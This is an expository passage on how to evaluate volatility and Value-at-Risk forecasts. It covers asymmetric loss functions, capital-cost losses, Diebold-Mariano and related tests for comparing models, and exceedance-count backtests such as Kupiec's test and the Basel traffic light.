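best h = (1/a) × log E[exp(a x)]

Under linex loss with parameter a > 0, the best forecast of a normal outcome is its mean plus a safety margin of a/2 times its variance. The best margin therefore grows with the variance, and a fixed margin can be worse than none. Suppose a = 1 and the margin is set for an average variance of 1. When the variance drops to 0.25, the expected loss is 0.187 with that margin and 0.133 without one.

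When the forecast is itself a variance and the proxy is the squared return, the outcome is not normal. For normal returns with variance σ², the formula gives

best h = −log(1 − 2aσ²) / (2a)

With a = 0.25 and a true variance of 1, the best forecast is 1.39. With a true variance of 1.5, the best forecast is 2.77, and with a true variance of 2 or more, the expected loss is infinite for every forecast. If returns follow a t distribution, the expected loss is infinite for any positive a.

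Noise in the proxy causes this margin. If the evaluator replaces the squared return with five-minute realised variance, the best forecast falls from 1.39 to 1.003, although neither the risk nor the user's attitude to it has changed.

Lin-lin loss multiplies the size of an underestimate by p and of an overestimate by q. The best forecast is the quantile of the outcome at level p/(p + q), whatever the outcome's distribution. Quantile loss is lin-lin loss applied to the return. If the loss penalizes underestimates twice as heavily as overestimates, the best variance forecast is the two-thirds quantile of the squared return, which for normal returns is only 0.94 times the variance. A user who chose this loss out of caution would reward forecasts that are slightly too low. The best forecast equals the variance when p/q is 2.15 for normal returns, but 2.75 for a t distribution with six degrees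 of freedom.

When the loss penalizes underestimation three times as heavily as overestimation, the best forecast is 1.32 times the variance and C beats A. A model can therefore do well under an asymmetric loss just because its forecasts are high. *Time-varying risk aversion and realized gold volatility* (Demirer, Gkillas and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier finding that boosting, which combines many weak predictors, benefits forecasters who lose more from underestimating gold volatility than from overestimating it. That benefit alone does not show that boosting produces better forecasts of the variance.

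Timothy Brailsford and Robert Faff proposed mean mixed error in 1996. The version that penalises underestimation averages the square root of the absolute error when the forecast is too low and the absolute error itself when it is too high. This penalises underestimates more heavily only when the error is below 1, because only then is the square root larger than the error. An underestimate of 0.0004 in decimals receives a penalty of 0.02, fifty times the error. In percent squared, the same error is 4 and the penalty is 2, half the error.

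The table shows the best forecast under each loss as a multiple of the true variance. Returns are normal with a volatility of 1%, and the squared return is the proxy for variance.

| Loss | Best forecast |
|---|---|
| LINEX, a = 0.25, returns in percent | 1.39 |
| Lin-lin, underestimates cost twice as much | 0.94 |
| Lin-lin, underestimates cost three times as much | 1.32 |
| Mean mixed error, returns in percent | 0.37 |
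| Mean mixed error, returns in decimals | 5.9 |
| Utility of an investor (described next) | 1.00 |

### An investor's utility

An asymmetric loss can leave the forecast undistorted. In *A Utility Based Comparison of Some Models of Exchange Rate Volatility*, West, Edison and Cho (1993) judge variance forecasts by the expected utility of an investor who uses them to divide money between assets. They find that underestimating the variance reduces utility more than an equivalent overestimate does.

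González-Rivera, Lee and Mishra (2004), in *Forecasting volatility*, write out this loss for an investor who chooses between shares and a safe asset. Let μ be the expected return on shares above the safe rate. Up to a positive factor and a term that does not depend on the forecast, the loss is

−1/(μ² + h) + ½ (μ² + x)/(μ² + h)²

They warn in a footnote that the usual variance forecast is not optimal under this asymmetric loss. However, if μ is known, the expected loss has zero slope exactly where h equals the true variance. The loss belongs to Patton's proxy-robust class, and when μ is negligible it is the member with b = −3, which is more asymmetric than QLIKE (b = −2).

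The asymmetry comes from the investor's decision. The best amount to hold in shares is inversely proportional to μ² + h, which is almost equal to h over one day. If the true variance is 1, a forecast of 0.5 doubles the holding and a forecast of 1.5 cuts it by a third. Lost utility grows with the square of the error in the holding, so the low forecast reduces utility nine times as much as the high one. A still has the lowest expected loss; B's is higher by 0.158 and C's by 0.065.

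West and colleagues applied their criterion to weekly data on five dollar exchange rates from 1973 to 1989. GARCH models tended to give the highest utility on average. They also did better on mean squared error, but less clearly.

The choice of loss mattered more when González-Rivera and colleagues compared 15 models on the S&P 500. A GARCH model that responds differently to positive and negative returns did best on utility, and a stochastic volatility model did best on quantile loss at the 5% level. The RiskMetrics forecast, which was designed for VaR, seemed to do worst on quantile loss.

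### Lopez's losses for a supervisor

Lopez (1999), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, proposed scoring VaR forecasts with losses that reflect a bank supervisor's concerns. Two of them are

- Count loss: 1 on exceedance days, 0 otherwise
- Magnitude loss: 1 + (r − v)² on exceedance days, 0 otherwise

where r is the return and v the VaR forecast. The table gives the expected losses in the running example, with returns in percent. The last column is for a forecaster who announces a VaR of −100% every day.

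| | A | B | C | −100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count loss | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Magnitude loss | 0.012 | 0.040 | 0.002 | 0 |

C beats A although A's forecast is correct, and the absurd forecast beats both. More data cannot change this, because lowering the VaR forecast may remove an exceedance or make it smaller but never creates one, so C's loss is no higher than A's on any day. Neither loss is consistent for a quantile, because the expected loss keeps falling as the VaR forecast falls.

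Lopez writes that accurate VaR estimates will have the lowest score "under very general conditions", but his own simulations contradict this. He drew 1,000 samples of 250 normal returns with variance 1 and compared the true model with others. Under the magnitude loss, the true model scored better than a model with variance 0.75 in 99.7% of samples, but it never scored better than models with variance 1.25 or 1.5. Both results arise because the loss favours the more cautious forecast, so the 99.7% does not show that the loss can identify the true model.

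In another simulation, volatility followed a GARCH process with normal returns. A model with the same GARCH parameters but t-distributed returns never scored worse than the true model, even though a test of whether its exceedance rate was 1% rejected it in 82% of samples.

Lopez accepts the preference for caution because supervisors worry about banks holding too little capital. The US rules he describes set capital at no less than three times the average VaR of the previous 60 days, and more after many exceedances, so a bank that reported a VaR of −100% would have to hold far more capital. Since the capital rule already discourages banks from overstating risk, the score only has to catch understatement. But a researcher who uses the same score to choose between models has no such rule to discourage overstatement.

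Lopez also suggests a way to judge a single bank. The supervisor assumes a distribution for returns, simulates the scores that a correct VaR would receive, and checks whether the bank's score is unusually high. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, notes that a high score may instead mean that the assumed distribution is wrong. Tests based only on exceedances avoid this problem. He concludes that loss-based backtests may be better suited to comparing models than to judging one. That is reasonable for a consistent loss, but Lopez's losses are easier to defend as an alarm for a single bank that understates its risk than as a way to compare models.

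### Adding the cost of capital

Thomas, Sarma and Shah (2003), in *Selection of Value-at-Risk models*, take the firm's side as well. Their firm's loss charges for capital on days without an exceedance:

- (r − v)² on exceedance days
- −c × v on other days

Here c is the cost of holding one unit of capital for a day, and −v is positive because v is negative. An absurdly low VaR is now expensive, so the expected loss has a minimum, but its position depends on c. For normal returns with a volatility of 1%, and with k = −v, the minimum is where

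c × [Φ(k) + k φ(k)] = 2 × [φ(k) − k Φ(−k)]

The left side is the extra cost of holding slightly more capital, and the right side is the resulting reduction in expected squared shortfall. The table gives the solution for several values of c, with returns in percent.

| Capital cost c | Best VaR | Days with an exceedance | Lowest loss among A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | −3.36% | 0.04% | C |
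| 0.001 | −2.92% | 0.18% | C |
| 0.0064 | −2.33% | 1.0% | A |
| 0.02 | −1.90% | 2.8% | B |
| 0.1 | −1.20% | 11.5% | B |

C has the lowest expected loss when c is below about 0.003, A when c is between 0.003 and 0.013, and B when c is higher. The loss does not include the VaR's probability level, so the true 1% VaR minimizes expected loss at only one value of c, and that value changes with volatility. If c stays at 0.0064 and volatility doubles, the forecast that minimizes expected loss has an exceedance rate of about 0.5%.

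The ranking also depends on the units of the returns, because the loss adds a squared amount to an unsquared one. An annual capital cost of 5% gives a c of about 0.0002 per trading day, which ranks C first when returns are in percent. Switching to decimals divides the squared shortfalls by 10,000 but the capital charge by only 100. This has the same effect on the ranking as raising c to 0.02, which puts B first.

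Abad Romero, Benito Muela and López Martín (2014), in *Role of the Loss Function in the VaR Comparison*, show how much the choice between a regulator's and a firm's loss function can matter. They forecast VaR for Brent crude oil with seven methods, removed those that failed any of five backtests, and scored the rest with six loss functions for regulators and five for firms. The backtests remove extremely cautious forecasts that could otherwise score best.

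| VaR level | Best under the regulator's losses | Best under the firm's losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | GARCH with a t distribution | GARCH with an extreme-value tail |
| 0.5% | Filtered historical simulation | GARCH with a t distribution |

Filtered historical simulation rescales past returns to current volatility. Within each group of loss functions, the same model performed best under every loss function. Abad Romero and colleagues conclude that the best model depends on who will use it.

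Their figures suggest a simpler explanation for much of this. Returns were in decimals, so the squared shortfalls were tiny. At the 0.1% level, the winning model's total under Lopez's magnitude loss was 3.0015, of which 3 came from counting its three exceedances. The magnitude loss was practically a count of exceedances, and the model with the fewest won at both levels.

Squared shortfalls made up about 0.1% or less of the total loss under Thomas and colleagues' loss function, so the capital charge determined the ranking. At the 0.5% level, the surviving model with the most exceedances ranked first.

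Abad Romero and colleagues also propose their own version of the firm's loss, which uses a market interest rate for c and charges it on r − v instead of −v. They argue that this measures the excess capital exactly, but a bank must set its capital before it knows the return. If A's forecast is −2.33% and the return is +5%, their loss charges interest on 7.33 points of capital, although the bank held only 2.33.

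The change makes the loss easier to fix. If the shortfall on exceedance days were not squared, the loss would be a multiple of quantile loss, and the best forecast would be the quantile at level c/(1 + c).

### When the costs are real

A firm should still take its costs into account. Christoffersen and Diebold quote Clive Granger and Paul Newbold's observation that symmetry is much harder to accept for a cost function than for a distribution. A bank that really faces the firm's loss with c = 0.001 should hold capital of 2.92%, rather than the true 1% VaR of 2.33%.

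But the 2.92% is a decision that combines the bank's view of risk with its costs. A bank with a higher capital cost would hold less capital, even if it had the same view of the risk. Someone who sees only the 2.92% cannot tell whether it comes from A's forecast and a low capital cost, or is the 1% VaR of a forecaster like C, who overestimates volatility.

The best amount of capital for a bank to hold can be a quantile of its loss distribution. Suppose each percentage point of uncovered loss costs the bank 100 times as much as holding a point of capital for a day. Extra capital is then worth holding as long as the probability that the loss exceeds capital is above 1 in 100, so the bank should hold its 1% VaR. If uncovered losses cost 1,000 times as much, it should hold its 0.1% VaR. Greater aversion to losses is then a reason to change the VaR level, and the forecaster can still report their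 actual estimate of the quantile.

### Keeping the forecast honest

To penalise underestimation, an evaluator can choose an asymmetric loss that is still smallest at the true value. Examples are a proxy-robust loss with a low b for variance and the logarithmic version of quantile loss for VaR. Under the logarithmic version, B's excess loss over A is about 1.9 times C's, compared with 1.4 times under ordinary quantile loss.

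Alternatively, the forecaster can issue an honest distribution, without adjusting it for costs, and the user can work out the cheapest decision from it. The evaluator then compares the costs of those decisions. The table does this for the firm's loss with c = 0.001. In the first row, the bank holds each forecaster's 1% VaR as capital. In the last row, it holds the amount that would be cheapest if that forecaster's distribution were correct.

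| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of holding the 1% VaR | 0.0044 | 0.0104 | 0.0032 |
| Capital chosen from the distribution | 2.92% | 2.28% | 3.73% |
| Expected cost of that choice | 0.0032 | 0.0047 | 0.0037 |

C does best in the first row because its mistaken VaR happens to be close to the amount the bank should hold. A does best in the last row because its decision minimises expected cost under the true distribution, so no other decision can cost less on average. This holds for any cost function with a finite expected cost, however asymmetric.

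The method needs a forecast of the whole tail, since a 1% VaR alone does not reveal how likely a return below −2.92% is.

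## Testing whether a difference in average loss is more than chance

Two equally good forecasters will almost always have different average losses in a finite sample. Before acting on a difference, an evaluator needs to know how often chance alone would produce one as large. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the standard test in 1995. It works with any of the losses discussed so far, because it uses only the daily losses and not the models that produced the forecasts.

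### The Diebold-Mariano test

The test has four steps:

1. For each day, subtract one forecaster's loss from the other's.
2. Average these differences.
3. Estimate the standard error of the average, allowing for dependence between days.
4. Divide the average by its standard error.

If the expected losses are equal and the sample is long, the t-ratio approximately follows a standard normal distribution. A value beyond 1.96 in either direction is then significant at the 5% level. For example, B's 1% quantile loss exceeds A's by 0.0042 on average, and the daily difference has a standard deviation of 0.057. Over 1,000 independent days the standard error is 0.057/√1,000 = 0.0018, so the t-ratio is typically about 2.3.

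Subtracting one model's loss from another's each day removes much of the noise, because a crash raises every model's loss. Bauer (2025), in *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts*, reports correlations of 0.95 to 0.99 between GARCH-type models. If two losses have the same variance and a correlation of 0.97, the standard error of their difference is about a sixth of what it would be if they were independent.

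The third step is the hardest. With n days, the variance of the average difference is approximately

(γ₀ + 2γ₁ + 2γ₂ + …) / n

where γ₀ is the variance of the daily difference and γₖ is its covariance with the difference k days earlier. The covariances matter when one model does better for weeks at a time, for instance throughout a turbulent spell.

*Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) lists the test's assumptions. The loss differences must be stationary (their behaviour does not change over time), their dependence must fade quickly, and their average must obey a central limit theorem. The paper also notes that even when these assumptions hold, the false-alarm rate can be far from 5% in small samples.

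Stationarity is often doubtful in finance, and Kratz (2017) calls it an important practical issue in *Discussion of “Elicitability and backtesting”*. If one model is better before a crisis and the other after, the change looks like very persistent dependence and inflates the standard error. In the simulations of *Theory of Low Frequency Contamination from Nonstationarity and Misspecification* (2021), the usual standard errors led to wrong false-alarm rates and serious losses of power. Plotting the cumulative loss difference helps reveal such a change.

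### Forecasts over several days

Suppose a bank forecasts the variance of its ten-day return every day. Consecutive outcomes then share nine of their ten days. If daily returns are independent and normal, squared ten-day returns that start k days apart have a correlation of (1 − k/10)². Together, these correlations make the variance of the average loss difference between two constant forecasts, compared by QLIKE or squared error, 6.7 times as large as it would be without overlap. An evaluator who ignores this will find a "significant" difference in about 45% of samples, even if the forecasts are equally good.

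*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) cites Diebold and Mariano's observation that the errors of ideal forecasts h days ahead are dependent over at most h − 1 days. Evaluators therefore usually include covariances up to lag h − 1 when they estimate the variance. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) gives them all full weight, while *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) uses a Newey–West-type correction, which gives longer lags less weight so that the estimated variance cannot be negative. In the ten-day example, the standard Newey–West weights capture only 5.05 of the 6.7, and the false-alarm rate is still about 9%. Evaluators who use these weights should include more than h − 1 lags.

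Both of these studies also multiply the t-ratio by a small-sample correction,

√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n]

With 250 forecasts, this factor is 0.998 for one-day forecasts and 0.96 for ten-day forecasts, so it matters little for daily VaR.

### Estimated parameters and nested models

Suppose a new forecaster also assumes a normal distribution with mean zero, but estimates the variance from the last 250 squared returns. The model is correct, but estimation error raises its expected NLL about 0.002 above A's. Whether the two forecasters are equally good depends on the hypothesis being tested. Bauer distinguishes tests about the parameter values that estimation would reach with unlimited data from tests about the parameters as estimated. The new forecaster would match A with unlimited data, but its actual forecasts are worse.

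A researcher who wants to know whether news helps to predict volatility may care how the models would compare with unlimited data, but a risk manager choosing a model for tomorrow should compare the forecasts as issued, including their estimation error.

The distinction matters most for nested models, where one is a special case of the other, such as a GARCH model with and without a term for news. If the news term is useless, the two models' forecasts converge as the estimation sample grows. The loss differences and their standard error then shrink towards zero together, so the t-ratio need not be normally distributed. The larger model also estimates more parameters, which tends to raise its loss, so the ordinary test may miss a news term that has predictive value. Todd Clark and Michael McCracken developed critical values for this case.

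In 2006, Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White instead kept the estimation window at a fixed length, so estimation error never disappears and the normal approximation can hold even for nested models. The conclusion then applies to the model together with its window and estimation method, so a model that loses with a 250-day window might win with a 1,000-day window.

### Could the better model have been known in advance?

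Giacomini and White also proposed a conditional test. Its null hypothesis is that, given what was known the day before, the expected loss difference is zero on every day. The evaluator chooses one or more test functions, which are variables known the day before, such as a constant and the latest volatility forecast. Multiplying each day's loss difference by these variables gives a vector z, and the test statistic is

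n × z̄′ Ω⁻¹ z̄

where z̄ is the average of z and Ω is the average of z z′. For one-day forecasts under the null, it approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are test functions.

Suppose one model's expected loss is 0.05 lower than another's on calm days and 0.05 higher on turbulent days, with equal numbers of each. The average difference is zero, so the ordinary test does not detect a difference. Multiplying each day's loss difference by a test function equal to 1 on calm days and −1 on turbulent days reveals the pattern. If the daily difference has a standard deviation of 0.4, the t-ratio for this product is about 4 after 1,000 days. The evaluator could then use each model when it is expected to do better.

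The result depends on the choice of test functions. Nolde and Ziegel used tests of the same form to check VaR forecasts, and found that the tests rejected even the optimal 1% forecasts when the test functions included recent exceedances. They decided against conditional tests for comparing a bank's model with a standard one, because different test functions can favour different models.

### How many days are needed?

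For independent days, a two-sided 5% test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference after about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / mean)²

days, where the mean and standard deviation are those of the daily loss difference. For B against A under Gaussian NLL, the difference is 0.281r² − 0.223. Its mean is 0.058 and its standard deviation 0.398, so n is about 370. Under squared error on squared returns, the difference is 0.72r² − 0.590, with mean 0.130 and standard deviation 1.018, so n is about 480. For the 1% quantile loss, the mean of 0.00418 and standard deviation of 0.0572 give about 1,470 days, or nearly six years.

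| Loss | Days to tell B from A | Days to tell C from A |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian NLL | 370 | 270 |
| Squared error on squared returns | 480 | 200 |
| Censored likelihood, threshold −1.645% | 1,140 | 640 |
| 5% quantile loss | 1,110 | 740 |
| 1% quantile loss | 1,470 | 1,090 |

NLL and squared error both rank two forecasts by comparing the average squared return with a cut-off, but their cut-offs differ. A scores better than B when the average is above 0.79 under NLL, or above 0.82 under squared error. The true variance is 1, so under NLL the average can fall further by chance before B scores better. A scores better than C when the average is below 1.24 under NLL, or below 1.28 under squared error, so here squared error tolerates more chance variation.

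Quantile loss needs more data because, on the 97% of days when the return is above B's VaR, the loss difference is the same whether the return is −1% or +3%. All the evidence in A's favour must come from the other 3% of days, about 46 in a sample of 1,470.

NLL's advantage comes from using the whole distribution, so a forecast with a worse VaR can have a better NLL. Suppose returns follow a t distribution with six degrees of freedom and a volatility of 1%. A normal forecast with a volatility of 1.10% then has the correct 1% VaR, but its expected NLL is 0.009 higher than A's. With enough data, an NLL test will select A, even though returns fall below A's VaR on 1.5% of days instead of 1%. The fat tails also mean that telling B from A by NLL takes about 920 days instead of 370.

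Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Discussion of “Elicitability and backtesting”*, recommend proper scores that emphasise the loss tail of the forecast distribution. They find that Diebold-Mariano tests distinguish between forecasting methods better with these scores than with VaR scores at levels up to 95% (the 5% VaR here).

### Short samples can favour the wrong model

The sample-size formula assumes that the t-ratio is nearly normal, which is a poor approximation for tail losses in short samples. Bauer simulated returns from a t distribution with four degrees of freedom and compared the true 1% VaR with that of a normal distribution. With a volatility of 1%, the two forecasts are −2.65% and −2.33%. The table shows how often a Diebold-Mariano test at the 5% level found each forecast significantly better under quantile loss.

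| Days | True VaR better | Normal VaR better |
|---|---|---|
| 251 | 0.9% | 3.8% |
| 500 | 2.3% | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| 2,500 | 15.2% | 0.3% |

With up to two years of data, a significant result was more likely to be wrong than right. The normal VaR has a slightly lower loss on every day when the return stays above it. Returns fall below it on only 1.5% of days, so about 2% of one-year samples contain no return below it. In those samples the normal VaR, which is the wrong forecast, has a lower loss by the same amount every day, so the estimated standard error is zero. In samples with one or two returns below it, the difference can still have the wrong sign and the standard error can be too small.

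When volatility changed over time, the normal VaR was significantly better in 10.1% of one-year samples and the true VaR in only 0.5%. With 2,500 days of data, the true model was significantly better in only 9% of samples for the 1% VaR, but in 73% for the 10% VaR. Scoring the 1% VaR and ES together raised the share from 9% to 34%.

Bauer also considered a bank that reports its 2.5% quantile as its 1% VaR. With constant volatility, the test detected this in 5% of one-year samples and 81% of ten-year samples. An insignificant difference over one year of 1% VaR forecasts is therefore very weak evidence that two models are equally good.

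### Comparing many models

An evaluator who compares 20 models with an equally good benchmark, using independent one-sided tests at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of finding at least one model that looks significantly better. White's reality check, published in 2000, corrects for testing many models. Its null hypothesis is that no model has a lower expected loss than the benchmark, and its test statistic is the largest average advantage that any model has over the benchmark.

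The evaluator finds the distribution of this maximum by bootstrapping the daily loss differences:

1. Draw blocks of consecutive days with replacement until the artificial sample is as long as the original, using the same days for every model.
2. Compute each model's average advantage in this sample and subtract its average advantage in the original data.
3. Record the largest result, and repeat many times.

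The blocks preserve dependence over time, and using the same days preserves the correlation between models. The p-value is the share of artificial samples in which the recorded maximum exceeds the actual one.

Subtracting the original average treats every alternative as if it were as good as the benchmark, even very bad ones. Suppose B is the benchmark, A is the only alternative, and average NLLs over 1,000 days equal their expected values. A's advantage of 0.058 is 4.6 standard errors, so the p-value is practically zero. Now add a model that always forecasts a volatility of 0.4%. Its average NLL is 1.65 higher than B's, but the standard error of that difference is 0.105, eight times A's. After the subtraction, the bad model's average advantage exceeds 0.058 in about 29% of bootstrap samples, so the p-value rises to 0.29 and the test no longer detects that A is better than B.

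Peter Hansen's 2005 test of superior predictive ability has the same null hypothesis but reduces this problem in two ways. It divides each model's average advantage by its standard error, so a noisy model no longer dominates the maximum. It also keeps the poor averages of clearly inferior models in the bootstrap. A model counts as clearly inferior if it is more than √(2 log log n) standard errors worse than the benchmark, or about 1.97 for 1,000 days. The bad forecaster in the example is nearly 16 standard errors worse, so it has almost no effect on the p-value.

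Both tests need a benchmark, and a rejection establishes only that at least one alternative is better than the benchmark. The model confidence set, which Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason published in 2011, needs no benchmark. Each round tests the null hypothesis that all remaining models have the same expected loss. In the version Bauer mainly uses, the evaluator subtracts the average loss of all remaining models from each model's loss, divides the difference by a bootstrapped standard error, and takes the largest value. If this value is too large compared with its bootstrap distribution, the evaluator removes the model that produced it and repeats the test. The procedure stops at the first round in which the null hypothesis is not rejected.

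With a 25% test level and enough data, the final set contains the best model with at least 75% probability. A large set may mean that the models are similar, or only that the data are uninformative.

The procedure has the same weaknesses as tail losses. Bauer applied it to five models when returns had very fat tails, with three degrees of freedom. These are the shares of samples in which the procedure eliminated three of the models under 1% quantile loss.

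| Model | 251 days | 1,000 days | 2,500 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| True model | 22% | 9% | 4% |
| Correct volatility, normal distribution | 2% | 5% | 11% |
| Constant volatility | 59% | 86% | 99% |

The procedure reliably removed the model that ignored changes in volatility, but with up to four years of data it removed the true model more often than the model whose tails were too thin. Bauer concludes that the procedure is not suitable for detecting overoptimistic VaR models at the 1% level.

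### A bank's model against a standard one

A supervisor can use a Diebold-Mariano test to compare a bank's internal model with a standard model. Fissler and colleagues subtract the standard model's average loss from the bank's, divide by the standard error, and sort the result into three zones. At the 5% level these are

| Zone | t-ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below −1.645 | The bank's model is significantly better |
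| Yellow | Between −1.645 and 1.645 | Neither is significantly better |
| Red | Above 1.645 | The bank's model is significantly worse |

(The Basel traffic light uses the same colours for exceedance counts.) The treatment of the yellow zone determines who bears the burden of proof. Yellow is a pass if a bank fails only when its model is significantly worse, but a fail if the bank must show that its model is better. Fissler and colleagues compare the stricter rule to drug approval, where a manufacturer is expected to show that a new medicine works.

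They tested the method on the two forecasters described at the start, one who knows each day's mean return and one who knows only the long-run distribution. When the bank was the informed forecaster, the comparative test of the 1% VaR put it in the green zone in 88% of 250-day samples and the yellow zone in the rest. Swapping the roles reverses the sign of the t-ratio, so an uninformed bank should land in the red zone in about 88% of samples. Traditional backtests tend to accept the uninformed bank's forecasts.

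Nolde and Ziegel used a harder setting, with nine estimated methods and an optimal forecaster who knew the simulated GARCH-type process. Over 5,000 days, the fully normal method was red against every other method for the 1% VaR, and the optimal forecaster was green against all nine under quantile loss. Two methods that assumed the wrong distribution when estimating volatility still had exceedance rates of 1.0%, which did not reveal the error.

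With 250 days, the optimal forecaster had a lower average quantile loss than most rivals in only about 70% of samples. In one unusually calm sample, it ranked last and the fully normal method ranked first. Nolde and Ziegel found that rankings became reasonably stable only with at least 1,000 days.

They also compared six methods on the NASDAQ Composite index, using 10,920 daily forecasts up to May 2016. Each method fits a GARCH-type model under a normal or skewed t distribution, then takes the 1% quantile from that distribution, from past standardised returns (filtered historical simulation), or from an extreme-value model of the tail. The average losses below are divided by 0.01, and the p-values are from tests of whether the exceedance rate is 1%.

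| Distribution | Quantile from | Exceedances | Average loss | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Same distribution | 2.3% | 3.850 | 0.000 |
| Normal | Past returns | 1.3% | 3.584 | 0.017 |
| Normal | Extreme-value model | 1.2% | 3.568 | 0.112 |
| Skewed t | Same distribution | 1.3% | 3.598 | 0.004 |
| Skewed t | Past returns | 1.2% | 3.590 | 0.046 |
| Skewed t | Extreme-value model | 1.1% | 3.565 | 0.181 |

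The fully normal method was rated red against all five others, and the fully skewed-t method was rated red against both extreme-value methods. For the 1% VaR, the choice of tail method therefore mattered more than the distribution used to fit the volatility model. For VaR and ES together at the 2.5% level, the two methods without a separate tail model were again rated red against most alternatives.

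A regulator who wanted to adopt such tests would first need an agreed standard model. Nolde and Ziegel note that the existing standardised approaches cannot fill this role because they do not produce forecasts of VaR or ES. They suggest filtered historical simulation with a skewed t distribution instead. A weak standard would make the green zone easy to reach, even for a model that understates risk. Nolde and Ziegel would keep a traditional backtest as the first stage, in line with current practice. Because many wrong models pass traditional backtests, they would add a second stage that compares the models of banks that pass with the standard model.

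The regulator would also have to specify the loss function. If a bank used B and the standard model were C, the long-run result would depend on whether the regulator chose ordinary or cubic quantile loss. For VaR and ES together, Nolde and Ziegel propose the logarithmic joint loss (FZ0).

A short sample is a further difficulty. If a bank used A and the standard model were B, the t-ratio for the 1% quantile loss would typically be only about −1.2 after 250 days. The bank would usually be in the yellow zone, and under the stricter rule it would fail even with a perfect model. Brehmer knew of no practical use of the three-zone approach in 2017.

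## Counting exceedances

A supervisor with no agreed standard model to compare a bank's forecasts against usually judges them by counting exceedances. If the 1% VaR is right every day, each day has a 1% chance of an exceedance, whatever happened before. The number of exceedances in n days then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Tests of this count are called tests of unconditional coverage because they ignore when the exceedances occur.

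A year has about 250 trading days, so a correct 1% VaR produces 2.5 exceedances a year on average, but the number varies a lot. It is zero in 8% of years and five or more in 11%.

### Kupiec's test

Paul Kupiec proposed the best-known test in 1995. It compares the probability of the observed count under two exceedance rates, the promised rate a and the rate that actually occurred. With x exceedances in n days, the statistic is

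LR = 2 × [x × log(x / (n a)) + (n − x) × log((n − x) / (n (1 − a)))]

The test statistic is zero when the observed exceedance rate equals a, and it grows as the observed rate moves above or below a. If the VaR is right, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom in a long sample, so a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

With seven exceedances in 250 days, the first term is 7 × log(7/2.5) = 7.21 and the second is 243 × log(243/247.5) = −4.46. The statistic is 2 × 2.75 = 5.50, so the test rejects the forecasts.

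| Exceedances in 250 days | LR | Rejected at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.03 | Yes |
| 1 | 1.18 | No |
| 2 | 0.11 | No |
| 3 | 0.09 | No |
| 4 | 0.77 | No |
| 5 | 1.96 | No |
| 6 | 3.56 | No |
| 7 | 5.50 | Yes |
| 10 | 12.96 | Yes |

When there are no exceedances, the first term of the statistic can be set to zero, because x × log x approaches zero as x does. This gives the 5.03 in the table. Campbell describes the statistic as undefined in this case because the formula contains the logarithm of zero. Code that does not handle this case returns an error or a missing value, which an evaluator may mistake for a pass.

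### One year is a small sample

The chi-squared approximation is poor with so few exceedances. Campbell gives a probability of about 38% that a correct VaR produces a statistic at least as large as the one for four exceedances. The exact binomial probability is 53%, because a year with zero or one exceedances also gives a statistic at least that large.

The same problem affects the false-alarm rate. This table shows how often Kupiec's test rejects each of the three forecasts at the nominal 5% level.

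| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected exceedances in 250 days | 2.5 | 7.8 | 0.5 |
| Rejected after 250 days | 9.5% | 67% | 63% |
| Rejected after 1,000 days | 5.5% | 99.8% | 96% |

After one year, the test rejects the correct forecast almost twice as often as it should. Most of these false rejections occur in the 8% of years without an exceedance.

An exact binomial test avoids the approximation. A supervisor who worries only about understated risk can reject a VaR when a correct one would have less than a 5% probability of producing at least as many exceedances as were observed. That probability is 10.8% for five exceedances and 4.1% for six, so the test rejects at six or more. It detects B in 80% of years and has a false-alarm rate of 4.1%, both better than for Kupiec's test. It does better because it is not designed to detect C, which it practically never rejects.

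An exact test needs more than a year of daily data to detect overstated risk. If a 99% VaR is correct, the probability of no exceedances in 250 days is 8.1%, which is not significant at the 5% level. Having no exceedances becomes significant only when the sample contains at least 299 days.

Campbell also cites Kupiec's calculation for a bank that reports its 3% quantile as its 1% VaR, which is nearly what B does. The chance of detecting this is 65% in one year and roughly 90% in two. Campbell says the test rejects at eight exceedances, but the probability of eight or more in the 255 days he uses is 50%, and 65% is the probability of seven or more. If returns are normal, such a bank's capital is about 20% too low, and with fat tails the shortfall can exceed 25%.

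Testing a less extreme quantile gives more exceedances to count. In *Backtesting Value-at-Risk Models*, Nieppola (2009) had only 250 days of data from a Finnish institutional investor, and therefore tested the 10% and 5% VaR as well as the 1% VaR. Testing B's 5% VaR with Kupiec's method raises the chance of detection in one year from 67% to about 80% and lowers the false-alarm rate to about 6%. But a model with a correct 5% VaR can still have a badly wrong 1% VaR.

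### The Basel traffic light

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, uses the same binomial probabilities. Its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* (chapter MAR99 of its rulebook) shows why it did not choose a single cutoff. Rejecting models with five or more exceedances would fail 10.8% of accurate models but still accept 12.8% of models with a true exceedance rate of 3% and 43.9% of those with a rate of 2%. Rejecting models with seven or more would fail only 1.4% of accurate models but accept 37.5% of those with a rate of 3%.

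The Committee therefore divides the counts into three zones. The amber zone, often called yellow, starts at the lowest count for which a correct VaR has at least a 95% chance of producing that many exceedances or fewer. The red zone starts where this chance reaches 99.99%. For 250 days, the amber zone starts at five exceedances and the red zone at ten. The zone determines a multiplier that the bank applies to its modelled capital.

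| Zone | Exceedances | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5 | 1.70 |
| Amber | 6 | 1.76 |
| Amber | 7 | 1.83 |
| Amber | 8 | 1.88 |
| Amber | 9 | 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

Under the older rules that Campbell describes, the multiplier ran from 3 to 4 and applied to VaR.

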